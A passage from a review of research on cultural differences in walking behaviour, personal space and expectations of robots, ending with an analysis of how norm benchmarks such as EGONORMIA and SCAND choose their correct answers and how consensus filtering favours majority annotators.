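| National University of Singapore | Campus, often outdoors | 10.0 | 31,848 | Left, less clear in narrow corridors |
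| Miraikan, Japan | Science museum | 12.4 | 21,322 | Left, less clear in narrow corridors |
| Keio, Japan | Campus | 3.8 | 5,095 | Less obvious |
| Extremadura, Spain | Campus | – | – | Not measured |

A program followed each pedestrian through the overhead video, and people then checked and corrected the tracks. Calibration converted positions in the image to positions on the ground, in metres. Marpally and colleagues discarded tracks shorter than 3.2 seconds and smoothed the rest. They marked parts of each scene as open areas, wide corridors (room for four or five people side by side) or narrow corridors (room for one or two). Their comparisons of walking behaviour include only people who averaged more than 0.5 metres per second.

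The speed comparison pooled every momentary speed along the tracks. Within a site, people walked at similar speeds in open areas and corridors. Pedestrians in Bonn and Singapore walked faster than those at Miraikan and Keio.

To find the passing side, the researchers took every pair of moving people who came within 4 metres of each other and recorded where one person was relative to the other's direction of travel when the two were closest. If you keep right when passing an oncoming person, that person is on your left at this moment. In Germany and at all three American sites, the other person was usually on the left. In Singapore and at Miraikan, the tendency was reversed but weaker, especially in narrow corridors.

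They used the same moments to measure personal space, averaging the distance between the two people in each direction. In open areas, the distance in front was similar everywhere, though slightly smaller in Germany and larger in the United States. In corridors, it was close to 2.5 metres in the United States and Singapore. People left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas.

### How far the differences are cultural

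Marpally and colleagues conclude that culture and the general character of a location influence walking speed more than layout does, but their data cannot separate the effect of culture from that of location. Museum visitors slow down to look at exhibits, and people outdoors have more room to walk quickly. The data include one site each from Germany and Singapore, so anything unusual about either site would look like a national trait.

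Crowding makes the passing results harder to interpret, because the sites in Japan and Singapore, where traffic keeps left, were more crowded than the German and American sites. The weaker preference in the Asian data could reflect a weaker norm or just the crowding. In a crowd, people follow one another in lanes and overtake, and the measure of passing side includes these encounters. When Aiko overtakes Ben on the right, he is on her left and she is on his right, so the two observations cancel out if the program counts both. Friends walking side by side would cancel out in the same way. A corridor with room for only one or two people also leaves little choice of side. The pattern was much clearer in Osaka, where density was fairly low and people were walking straight through, which suggests that the Japanese convention is stronger than the museum data imply.

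The distances have other limitations. Two people who pass each other in straight lines are closest when side by side, so a closest approach directly in front usually involves one person following another and doesn't measure how near people let someone come head-on. The 4-metre limit also leaves out anyone who kept further away. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing side gaps too much to culture, because corridors with the same label can have different widths.

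Timing adds another error because the processed tracks contain only 2.5 positions per second. Two people approaching each other at 1.3 metres per second, about the average in the Bordeaux experiment, together cover roughly a metre between one position and the next. If they pass 60 centimetres apart, the smallest recorded distance could be as much as 79 centimetres.

In the *ACME* data, operators in Singapore and Spain steered the robots remotely and could make them say "Excuse me" or "Please give way". Operators in Japan walked along holding suitcase-shaped robots and said "Excuse me" themselves, but much less often. This difference seems to reflect how the robots were operated rather than Japanese reserve. Marpally and colleagues point out that the operators in Japan had more control over their robots, and that pedestrians reacted mainly to the person holding the handle.

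The researchers also trained programs to predict where pedestrians will walk next, using two older datasets with about 40 minutes of video in total. The newest program's average error was 0.21 metres on the older data, 0.31 metres on *ACME* and 0.54 metres on *ACME*'s moving pedestrians alone. A program trained on data from a few places may therefore predict poorly elsewhere, although differences in setting could cause these errors as easily as differences in culture.

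Even perfect tracks would record only what people did, and people's approval of a robot may not depend on whether it follows the local habit. *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors* cites a study in which a country's driving side had no significant effect on how observers rated robots that followed a corridor wall.

### Preferred distances in 42 countries

*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest comparison of the distances people find comfortable, a 2013 survey of 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. Each participant saw two human figures at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres, imagined being one of them, and marked how close the other could come during a conversation before they felt uncomfortable. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person. The picture reduced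 the need for translation, which can distort comparisons between countries.

The researchers then estimated how the answers varied with participants' age and gender and with characteristics of their countries. The table gives the statistically significant effects in centimetres.

| | Stranger | Acquaintance | Close person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 135.1 | 91.7 | 31.9 |
| Women compared with men | +3.7 | +2.7 | – |
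| Each additional year of age | – | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Each additional degree of average temperature | −0.82 | – | +1.27 |

The effects of age and gender are small. A 70-year-old would want an acquaintance to stand about 4 centimetres further away than a 20-year-old. Climate has a larger effect. If one place is 20 degrees warmer than another, the model predicts that people in the warmer place will let strangers come 16 centimetres closer but keep close friends or partners 25 centimetres further away. Sorokowska and colleagues suggest that people in cold places may stand closer to loved ones to keep warm, but they did not test this. National development, favouritism towards one's own group, disease levels and population growth had no significant effect.

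All three averages fall within the zones that Hall described for acquaintances, strangers and intimates. This only partly supports Hall, since the researchers based the three questions on the same categories. The results fit less well with Hall's idea that people in southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab world belong to "contact cultures" and stand closer together. Lifehacker Australia lists Saudi Arabia among the countries with large preferred distances, along with Romania, Hungary, Turkey and Uganda.

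Romania had the largest distance from strangers of 42 countries, according to Quartz's *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person*. But the Romanian sample contained only 56 people, 48 of them women. The gender imbalance matters little, because women's distances averaged only 3.7 centimetres more than men's, which would add about 1 centimetre to Romania's figure. The small sample is a bigger concern. In all 42 countries, the researchers recruited participants through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls, so even the larger samples may not represent a whole population.

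The answers also concern an imagined conversation. Someone who wants a stranger to stay 135 centimetres away while talking may not mind the stranger walking past much closer for a second. Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences and actual behaviour can differ.

Later work confirms that personal distance differs between countries, but it does not confirm that countries always rank in the same order. For *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues (2026) showed figures on a screen to 305 students in Madrid, Trento and Nagasaki. The Japanese students accepted closer approaches than the Spanish and Italian students, the reverse of what Hall's division would predict. However, women made up 69% of the Italian group but only 30% of the Japanese one, and each country was represented by students from one city.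 Iandolo and colleagues also caution that norms about closeness may not carry over from real encounters to screens, which matters for robot scoring because people who label videos of robots also judge distance on a screen.

Preferred distances can also change quickly. Croy, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *COVID-19 and social distancing*, compared a survey from before the pandemic with one from 2021 and found that preferred distances had risen in every country, by 54% overall, enough to turn 135 centimetres into 208. A table of national distances from 2013 would therefore have been badly out of date by 2021. *Personal space increases during the COVID-19 pandemic* also found a rise when real and virtual people approached participants, so the effect was not limited to questionnaires.

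### Differences within a country

Haim-Nachum, Sopp and colleagues (2024), in *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances*, provide a direct estimate of how much country matters. They gave 2,986 adults in various countries a timed task in which a stranger or a friend approached. Their statistical model splits the variation in preferred distance into a part between countries and a part between people in the same country:

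country's share = 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.98) ≈ 0.26

About three-quarters of the variation lay within countries, so knowing someone's country would reduce the typical error in guessing their preferred distance by about 14%. This is only slightly more than the reduction of a tenth from knowing their cultural values. Two-thirds of participants reported some form of childhood maltreatment, and those who reported more of it wanted more distance from both friends and strangers, so the share of variation within countries could differ in the general population.

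The evidence on gender is mixed. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* and Sorokowska and colleagues both found that women prefer more distance, whereas Haim-Nachum and colleagues found no significant difference and most older studies found that women stand closer. The gap may depend on the country. In the 42-country survey, it was especially large for strangers in several places, including Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. The survey did not specify the gender of the person approaching, which can also matter. In *An Investigation Into Interpersonal and Peripersonal Spaces of Chinese People*, participants wanted a man to stay beyond their reach but let a woman come within it. In *Perceived Interpersonal Distances*, Chen, Lee and Rahman (2023) tested 100 young Taiwanese and 100 young Southeast Asians and found that the other person's gender affected distance,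 as did whether that person wore a mask.

Individuals differ widely even within a single experiment. The Chinese participants wanted an average of 73.9 centimetres in front of them, with a standard deviation of 18.6. If their preferences followed a bell curve, a gap of 60 centimetres would be too small for about 77% of them. An average difference of 4 centimetres between men and women is small by comparison, so a robot that set its distance by gender would still misjudge most individuals.

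The effect of age is slightly more consistent than that of gender, since Sorokowska and colleagues and several earlier studies found that older people prefer more distance. But their figures describe comfort in conversation, and an older person who walks unsteadily may need far more than 4 extra centimetres from a moving robot.

The large comparisons provide little information about disability. Sorokowska and colleagues asked participants only for their age and sex, and *ACME*'s tracks have no labels for age, gender or disability. *Personal space regulation is affected by unilateral temporal lesions beyond the amygdala* links damage on one side of the brain to changes in preferred distance, but an engineer cannot use that to decide how much room to leave a wheelchair user or someone with a white cane. Adding labels to the tracks would not fully solve the problem, because tracking reduces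 each person to a point. If two points are 90 centimetres apart and both people have shoulders 45 centimetres wide, the gap between them is 45 centimetres. If one of them uses a wheelchair 65 centimetres wide, the gap is 35 centimetres, and that person's hands may be on the wheels.

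## What people in different countries expect of robots

People may not expect a robot to keep the same distances and conventions that they keep with one another, so researchers have to study those expectations in experiments with robots. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021), in *Making Appearances*, found that people are more lenient towards a robot that breaks a social norm than towards a person who does. A VLM that penalises a robot for passing a pedestrian in a way that would be rude for a person could therefore be stricter than the pedestrian.

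*Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviews 50 studies of how culture affects people's responses to robots. Many found differences between countries, but the reviewers warn that low statistical power and inconsistent methods make it hard to generalise. The studies over-represent Japan and the United States. The robots differ greatly in size and shape, and some participants saw only pictures or videos.

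### How close a robot should come

Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots*, tested 12 Arab and 12 German participants with Nao, a robot 56 centimetres tall. In one task, participants imagined two robots chatting and placed one at a comfortable distance from the other. In another, they placed a robot and then themselves for a three-way conversation. The robots stood still and did not speak. The table gives the average distances in centimetres.

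| Distance | Arab participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Between the robots, two-way conversation | 40 | 42 |
| Between the robots, three-way conversation | 60 | 59 |
| From participant to robots, three-way conversation | 66 | 86 |

Both groups left similar distances between the robots, but the Germans stood 20 centimetres further from them. Individuals within each group differed by about as much, with standard deviations of 20 centimetres among the Arab participants and 26 among the Germans. If the distances follow bell curves, a randomly chosen German would stand further away than a randomly chosen Arab about 73% of the time. Twelve people are very few to represent either Germany or the whole Arab world.

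In a second experiment, the robots walked up to each participant and stopped at 65 centimetres in one trial and 85 in the other. Each group was evenly split over which distance they preferred. About half of the participants had not noticed any difference. The robots' nonsense speech and wandering gaze distracted others, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them. Among those who noticed the distance, five of six Arabs preferred the closer one and four of seven Germans preferred the further one. Eresha and colleagues call these results inconclusive, and Lim and colleagues add that using mostly the same people in both experiments gives individual quirks too much influence.

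Participants' attitudes to robots were a better guide to the distance they preferred than their culture was. Those who preferred the closer setting had scored lower on a questionnaire about negative attitudes towards robots (2.75 against 3.68), whatever their culture. The Arab and German average scores were almost the same.

*Cultural differences in how an engagement-seeking robot should approach a group of people* (2014) compared more countries but used a virtual robot. According to Lim and colleagues, 86 Americans, 66 Argentinians and 29 Chinese people judged where it should position itself, and the Chinese participants preferred it closer to the group. The American participants were on average 13 years older than the Chinese ones, so age could explain part of the difference.

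A robot's posture can affect how close people let it come as much as their nationality does. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) had a 1.18-metre-tall humanoid robot walk towards 41 seated people from a university community. Each person clicked a mouse to stop the robot when it was as close as they found comfortable. When the robot held its arms straight out, 45 centimetres in front of its body, people stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres further away than when its arms hung down. This difference is larger than the 20-centimetre one between Arabs and Germans, although the two experiments used different robots and tasks.

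Gao and colleagues also estimated how close the robot could come before more than 20% of people would stop it, and this distance ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 metres. A table of national distances would not capture this variation unless it also covered the robot's posture. In their planning example, a robot with outstretched arms could not come within 1.10 metres without exceeding the 20% limit, but it could if it paused on the way and lowered its arms.

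Findings like these have led to a shift, described by Bu and colleagues, from measuring the right zone for each situation to having the robot respond to people's gaze, posture and gestures. This lets a robot adjust to the person in front of it without guessing their nationality. But it still has to interpret the gestures, and Bu and colleagues note that the same gesture can mean different things in different cultures.

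### Conflicting norms in the home

Distance is only one of the things a household robot has to get right. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, listed ten norms for such a robot:

- **Safety:** protect people from danger.
- **Consideration:** take account of people's feelings.
- **Privacy:** protect people's privacy.
- **Security:** keep sensitive information secure.
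- **Efficiency:** finish the task efficiently.
- **Compliance:** obey social rules.
- **Command:** follow the owner's orders.
- **Accommodation:** adapt to what people are doing.
- **Honesty:** tell the truth.
- **Loyalty:** serve the owner's interests.

They then wrote 15 scenarios in which these norms conflict. The later work RobotValues draws on this design for its own norms. In an online survey, 301 Americans and 435 people in mainland China rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows average ratings for five scenarios. The last column gives the effect size, partial eta squared, which here is the share of the variation in ratings associated with country.

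| Scenario | Robot's action | US | China | Share associated with country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approaches on the robot's side of a hallway | Keep right | 2.65 | 3.34 | 4.1% |
| | Move left to accommodate them | 5.61 | 4.64 | 8.8% |
| Someone asks about an outfit | Judge it honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 | 4.8% |
| | Be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10.0% |
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 | 3.9% |
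| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 1.5% |
| Dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 | 5.7% |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39.0% |
| Payment details missing for a grocery order | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 | 5.2% |
| | Look up past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 | 3.7% |

Every difference is statistically significant, but for nine of the ten actions at least 90% of the variation is within countries. A robot that always chose the highest-rated action would behave the same way in both countries in three of the five scenarios. It would move aside in the hallway, ask about payment, and discreetly tell the owner about the allergy. Both groups preferred telling the owner discreetly to the two allergy actions in the table. The robot would behave differently only in the outfit and bathroom scenarios, and the Chinese group only slightly preferred knocking.

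From the hallway result, Li and colleagues conclude that Chinese participants would prefer the robot to obey the keep-right rule. But these participants' average rating was still below the midpoint of 4, so the figures support only the weaker claim that they objected less to the robot keeping right than participants in the other country did. A reward that always favoured keeping right would make the delivery robot go against the average preference in both countries whenever someone was walking on the wrong side.

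Circumstances often mattered more than country. Whether the emergency was a fire or a burst pipe accounted for 10.3% of the variation in support for going straight in, while country accounted for 3.9%. In the hallway, whether the person was elderly, disabled or a healthy adult accounted for 7.4% of the variation in support for keeping right, while country accounted for 4.1%. Chinese participants preferred tact towards the robot's owner and the owner's friends, but honesty towards a stranger, rating honesty at 5.61 and tact at 4.47 in that case.

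Several features of the survey could exaggerate the differences. Li and colleagues reported the most informative findings, which covered six of the 15 scenarios, so the gaps in the other nine may be smaller. The Americans were about ten years older on average, and the Chinese sample had a higher share of women. The two groups may also have used the scale differently. All ten Chinese averages in the table lie within 1.4 points of the midpoint, while the American averages range from 1.66 to 5.97.

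The broader interpretation is also doubtful. Li and colleagues suggest that Americans see a robot more as a machine that should follow rules and orders, and cite higher American ratings for actions such as always telling the truth. But in their sixth scenario, where the robot has witnessed an accident, Americans rated always telling the truth at 3.99 when the owner was responsible and 4.70 when the owner was not. The average across both countries was 4.71, so the Chinese average must have been higher.

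### Danger and trust

The largest difference in the survey, over doing nothing about the allergy, may reflect how dangerous participants think allergies are rather than what they value. Li and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common in Asian countries and that people there take them less seriously. If so, Chinese participants may care just as much about the guest's safety. A reward model trained on these ratings could wrongly learn that Chinese users put table manners above safety, and a robot trained with it might keep quiet about a severe allergy.

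Other studies compare trust in robots more generally. In one that Lim and colleagues describe, 355 people at a technology exhibition in Dubai gave their views on a humanoid robot, and Southeast Asians were the only group with a positive attitude to such a robot providing medical treatment. Lim and colleagues also report that Japanese participants felt safer with a robot than Australians did. The best-known comparison for vehicles is the Moral Machine, a 2016 survey that asked people from more than 200 countries for their ethical views on self-driving cars and found important differences between cultures.

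An engineer cannot learn from these answers how fast a robot may approach someone or how early it should brake. International standards for industrial robots set requirements for physical safety but, as Gao and colleagues point out, do not define when a physically safe approach becomes unacceptable to the person.

### Cooperating with a machine

Some robot behaviour works only if people cooperate with it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two cars meeting where a broken-down truck narrows the road. If both slow down, both get through. But a driver who expects the other car to slow down can push on and save time.

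To study such situations, Karpus and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play one of two games for small sums of money, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation. The table shows how many people cooperated with another human and with an AI.

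| Role | Japan, with human | Japan, with AI | US, with human | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second player's choice in the Trust game is the clearest test, because that player already knows that the first has cooperated. The odds of cooperating are the share who cooperate divided by the share who do not. Among Americans, the odds were 75/25 = 3.0 with a human and 34/66 ≈ 0.52 with an AI, a fall of about 83%. Among Japanese participants, the odds fell from 66/34 ≈ 1.9 to 56/44 ≈ 1.3, or about 35%.

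Karpus and colleagues write that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan, but their data don't rule it out. The fall in Japan was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a 67% fall to a 28% rise. The evidence that Japan differs from the United States is stronger in this role, though in the Prisoner's Dilemma the two countries did not differ significantly among people who expected cooperation.

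Guilt may explain the result. Among people who had exploited a cooperative AI, the average guilt rating on a 0–6 scale was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. In *Philosophy: cultural differences in exploitation of artificial agents*, a statement from his university, LMU Munich, Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might therefore catch on in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. The experiment was very different from traffic, since the AI had no body and each person played once. The Japanese data also date from 2021 and the American data are older, so neither reflects people's experience with today's AI.

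The finding still matters for rewards, because a robot rewarded for giving way could spend much of its time waiting in places where people readily take advantage of machines.

Cooperation rates with an AI mean little without a human baseline. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, tested more than 50,000 people in 125 nationally representative samples and found that cooperation between people also varies systematically by country. Karpus and colleagues allowed for this by comparing AI and human partners within each country. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found that the gender label on an AI partner also influenced how people treated it. However, Lim and colleagues cite a survey of 237 people in Austria, Japan and the United States that found no clear differences between countries in whether people thought they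 should help a robot that had failed at its task.

### Care robots with cultural profiles

CARESSES, a project funded by the European Union and Japan, built cultural expectations into a robot and tested it in care homes. In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) used the humanoid robot Pepper with separate knowledge bases for English, Indian and Japanese culture. Residents chose the culture they mainly identified with, so an Indian resident of an English care home could have the Indian knowledge base.

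With an English resident, the robot would start with a wave and topics such as football, Hollywood films and the Second World War. It stored the resident's answers and used them to make further guesses. If the resident said they liked sumo wrestling, for example, it would infer that they might enjoy other aspects of Japanese culture. In the second week, it relied more on what it had learned about the individual.

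A control robot used a smaller, generic knowledge base and had no information about the resident's culture. It might bow to an English resident and ask about sumo or Bollywood. It stored individual answers but did not use them to make guesses about related topics. A third group of residents had no robot.

*The CARESSES study protocol* set a target of 45 participants, but only 33 completed the trial: 15 English, 15 Indian and 3 Japanese. Those with a robot could use it for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Emotional wellbeing improved significantly among residents with the culturally adapted robot compared with those who had no robot, and it also improved when the researchers combined both robot groups. Loneliness fell slightly, but not significantly.

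Middlesex University's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020) presents the trial as evidence that culturally competent robots improve mental health. But both significant results compare having a robot with not having one, so the benefit could come from the company, music and video calls that either robot offered. The control robot was also a weak comparison. Even if the adapted robot had clearly outperformed it, that would show only that guesses based on culture work better than random ones, not that they work better than asking residents what they like.

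CARESSES can be criticised for stereotyping its users. An English resident who dislikes football and doesn't want to discuss the war has to correct the robot first, and inferring an interest in Japanese culture in general from an interest in sumo treats one hobby as a sign of a whole identity. But the profile was only a starting point, and residents' own answers could override it. Nationality may also be a poor starting point for care robots. Lim and colleagues describe a survey of 27,801 people in the European Union in which attitudes to robots caring for older people were similarly ambivalent across countries. Younger, educated and urban men tended to be more receptive.

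CARESSES did not use its cultural profiles to decide how close the robot should be. Researchers placed the robot within about 90 centimetres of each resident, who could ask for it to be nearer or further away. For safety, it stayed there throughout the session and only turned to face the resident.

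## Whose agreement the norm datasets record

A dataset of norms usually stores one correct answer for each video, picture or story, even when people disagree about how close a robot should come or whether it should interrupt a dinner. Researchers may take that answer from a guidebook, from paid annotators or from their own driving. Many then apply consensus filtering, keeping only the items on which the annotators agree. A model that scores well on such a dataset has matched the judgments of the people who chose the answers, and they often live in one country.

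### How *EGONORMIA* got its answers

Rezaei and colleagues built *EGONORMIA*'s 1,853 questions about first-person videos in four stages:

1. They started from Ego4D, a collection of 3,650 hours of first-person video of everyday life. They looked for moments involving several people and took up to three for each combination of setting and action. This gave 4,446 clips.
2. A VLM described each clip. A language model then invented three variations on the situation and wrote a suitable action and justification for the original and for each variation. In the prompt's example, a pet owner beside a road should keep the dog on a leash, but a blind person should let a guide dog lead. The action for the original situation became the proposed correct answer, and the other three became wrong answers. "None" was the fifth option.
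3. Language models removed harmful or impossible actions, and questions that a model could answer without the video.
4. Two paid validators had to agree on the best action. If no option was right, they could write their own, and the researchers then reconciled the answers or dropped the question. This stage halved the number of questions, and a final check for difficulty and variety removed another 15%.

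The validators could overrule the language model, but it had already shaped their options. The model was instructed to avoid words describing emotion or manner, so that the wording would not give the answer away. Under this instruction, an option could say "walk past the person" but not "walk past the person slowly". Many norms about movement concern how an action is done, including how fast.

The questions cover seven categories of norm: safety, privacy, proxemics, politeness, cooperation, coordination (adjusting in advance to what others will do) and communication (making one's intentions clear). Rezaei and colleagues define proxemics by boundaries that depend on culture and situation, yet each question has only one best answer.

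People around the world recorded Ego4D (Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues, 2023, *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*), but Rezaei and colleagues' 90 validators all lived in the United States, and 58% of them were White. They were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About a third of the 350 people who took a screening test passed. The test checked whether they followed instructions and whether they could identify the best actions and justifications, so it would have excluded careless workers, and perhaps also careful ones whose norms differed from the researchers'.

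The reported total of 3,095 annotations is also too low, since two for each of the 1,853 questions would make 3,706. Unless the reported total leaves out some annotations, some questions had only one validator.

After choosing an answer, the validators watched the next part of the video and recorded whether the person had done what they chose. They could no longer change their answer. Their records can be used to compare what American validators approved of with what people actually did, the distinction Cialdini and colleagues drew in their parking garage study.

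### What the human score measures

A model gets a question right only if it chooses both the best action and the best justification. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 53.7% of the questions right, while people got 92.4%. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. Every model tested dates from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Researchers still refer to the benchmark, and *NoRA* (2026), a newer test of norms in first-person situations, names it as the closest earlier work.

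Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misreading the scene. But the validators' answers determine what counts as an error, so a model that correctly applied another country's norm could be marked wrong and appear to have reasoned badly.

The human score is high partly because Rezaei and colleagues wanted questions on which people agree and removed those on which the validators could not agree. They acknowledge that norms differ between cultures and present the benchmark as a description of norms, not a guide to what they should be.

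One of their experiments nevertheless uses the answers as guidance. They stored half of the questions with written descriptions of the scenes. For each new video, a VLM described the scene, and a program found the five stored scenes with the most similar descriptions and added their correct actions to the prompt. On questions outside the stored half, this raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%. Randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3%, so the similarity of the scenes mattered. On 11 questions about videos from a robot's viewpoint, GPT-4o got five right with this help and people got eight.

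The experiment shows that a few examples can change a model's judgment without retraining. It also shows how one country's norms could spread. If the care home in Seoul used this method, its robot's prompt would contain five answers that Americans had approved.

### Written collections of etiquette

Many researchers start from existing written norms. Yerukola and colleagues took theirs from three text benchmarks and turned them into pictures. Their annotators could reject bad pictures but not add norms that the benchmarks had left out.

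*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) takes etiquette rules for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, a guide that Australian organisations created to teach the Australian public about other cultures. The Atlas draws on interviews with people from the communities it describes and is checked by community experts, religious leaders and academics. GPT-4 turned the rules into 2,633 short stories, each labelled "yes" (acceptable), "no" or "neutral". In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's house. The label for Egypt is "no" because the rule there is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance.

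Three workers from a pool in the United States, Mexico and India checked the labels for 300 of the stories. They approved an average of 84.2% of what they checked. But they only had to confirm that each story fitted its rule and that the rule matched the Atlas, which they could do without knowing whether Egyptians really leave food on their plates.

The human score comes from a small sample too. Graduate students from India, China and South Korea judged 36 stories about those countries, and scored 91.6% when they knew only the country and a general value such as respect for the host. Their score is no evidence about the other 72 countries. Rao and colleagues also warn that the Atlas records only each country's dominant customs. An Egyptian whose family always finishes the plate, for example, would be marked wrong on Michael's story.

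*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) relied more directly on the people it was meant to describe. Annotators used an AI system to help them write questions from their own experience, such as one about Singaporeans who reserve a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on it. Five people of the relevant nationality, who had lived mainly in the country or region before the age of 18, then answered each question. *CulturalBench* kept a question only if at least four of the five chose the same answer, which cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696, covering 45 countries and regions.

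*SafeWorld* (2024) tests whether language models respect cultural safety, which it defines as keeping to a society's norms, and legal safety, which it defines as obeying government policy. A researcher can read a law to check what it requires, but has to rely on someone's account of a custom. Under the definition of cultural safety, advice that suits a minority could count as unsafe because it departs from the established norm.

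### Driving and walking as the correct answer

Datasets for social navigation often consist of recordings of someone steering a robot or walking through a crowd. The researchers treat these recordings as examples of good behaviour without putting them to a vote.

Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) recorded people steering two robots for the *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*. Nguyen and colleagues recorded people walking for the MuSoHu dataset, with the sensors on a helmet instead of a robot. Payandeh, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Social-LLaVA*, added written annotations to selected SCAND scenes to create SNEI, a dataset for training VLMs.

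| Dataset | Where | Amount | Who set the example | Treated as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAND | University of Texas at Austin | 8.7 hours | Four drivers, including two of the researchers | How they steered |
| MuSoHu | George Mason University and the Washington DC area | About 20 hours | Seven or 13 walkers (the paper gives both numbers) | How they walked |
| SNEI | Scenes from SCAND | About 2,000 scenes | Human annotators | The action they wrote down |

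The passers-by appear in the recordings but did not help decide what counted as correct. In MuSoHu, many of the walkers covered the same route three times, once casually, once normally and once in a rush, and their distance from other people could vary with how hurried they were. Nguyen and colleagues describe all of this walking as socially compliant and label the rushed trips. A robot trained without those labels could learn the distances a hurried person keeps and use them even when there is no rush.

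Even the four SCAND drivers had different styles. Karnan and colleagues trained a program to tell two of them apart from ten seconds of driving on the same road. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that there is more than one socially compliant way to drive, which follows only if both drivers were behaving well. The test used only four drives, so the program may also have relied on other differences between the drives, such as crowd size.

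These differences matter because Karnan and colleagues trained a robot to imitate the drivers by minimising squared error, which pulls its behaviour towards the average. For example, one driver might pass half a metre to the left of someone standing in the way, and the other half a metre to the right. If the robot cannot tell which driver to copy, the average path leads straight into the person.

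Fourteen people who met the robot indoors rated it 4.39 out of 5 for social compliance, compared with 2.86 for a standard planner. These ratings are better evidence than the drivers' own confidence because they come from people who shared the space with the robot. But the standard planner was a weak comparison, since its developers had not designed it to be considerate. Karnan and colleagues warn that the data come from a single city and may contain regional habits, such as keeping right and overtaking on the left.

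SNEI adds another layer of judgment to the same recordings. Payandeh and colleagues acknowledge that a scene may have several socially compliant actions, or none that people agree on, and that a model trained on SNEI may do worse in another country. Later users have treated the labels as more definite. Xiao and Yamasaki (2026), in *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, describe SNEI as 325 images with labels from four annotators, and used 60 of them as a test. They gave a model a point only if its action matched the recorded one:

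accuracy = (number of matching actions) / (number of images)

With the best prompt, GPT-4o scored 38 out of 60 (63%). In one of the example images, a person is crossing the robot's path and the correct action is to turn right. Payandeh and colleagues describe a similar situation in which the correct action is to stop and wait. A model that always waited for people to cross would be wrong in the first case and right in the second, although many pedestrians would be happy with it in both.

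Xiao and Yamasaki suggest that varied surroundings and two types of robot reduce the risk of learning a few annotators' biases. More variety should help a model recognise new scenes, but it does not add annotators.

### A worked example of consensus filtering

Suppose 100 videos show a robot meeting a pedestrian, and annotators choose the better of two actions for each. People in regions A and B agree on 60 of the videos. On the other 40, everyone in A prefers one action and everyone in B prefers the other. Two annotators judge each video, and the researchers keep a video only if both agree. New people from both regions then take a test made up of the kept videos and press the wrong button 5% of the time.

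The result depends on where the two annotators come from. The last row of the table gives averages.

| The two annotators | Videos kept | Divided videos kept with A's answer | Divided videos kept with B's answer | Test score, people from A | Test score, people from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each region | 60 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Both from A | 100 | 40 | 0 | 95% | 59% |
| Random pair from a pool that is 80% A | 87.2 | 25.6 | 1.6 | 93% | 69% |

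With one annotator from each region, all 40 videos on which the regions disagree are dropped from the test. The human score of 95% is accurate for the remaining 60 but doesn't cover the other 40, which nobody answers. A model could give region A's answer on all 40 and still get a perfect score on the test.

If both annotators come from A, the filter removes nothing, and A's preferences become the correct answers to the 40 divided videos. If the researchers also test only people from A, they will again report a human score of 95%, and they could not tell from that score that people from B score 59%.

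The mixed pool favours the majority more than its share of annotators justifies, although it looks fairer. The chance that both annotators come from A is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both come from B is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Region A therefore supplies 80% of the annotators but decides 94% of the divided videos that are kept (25.6 out of 27.2).

*EGONORMIA* is closest to the second row, because all its validators lived in the United States. Its filter removed questions on which Americans disagreed, but could have kept questions on which Americans agree with each other but not with people elsewhere. The human score of 92.4% cannot show how many such questions remain.

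### Removing disagreement or publishing it

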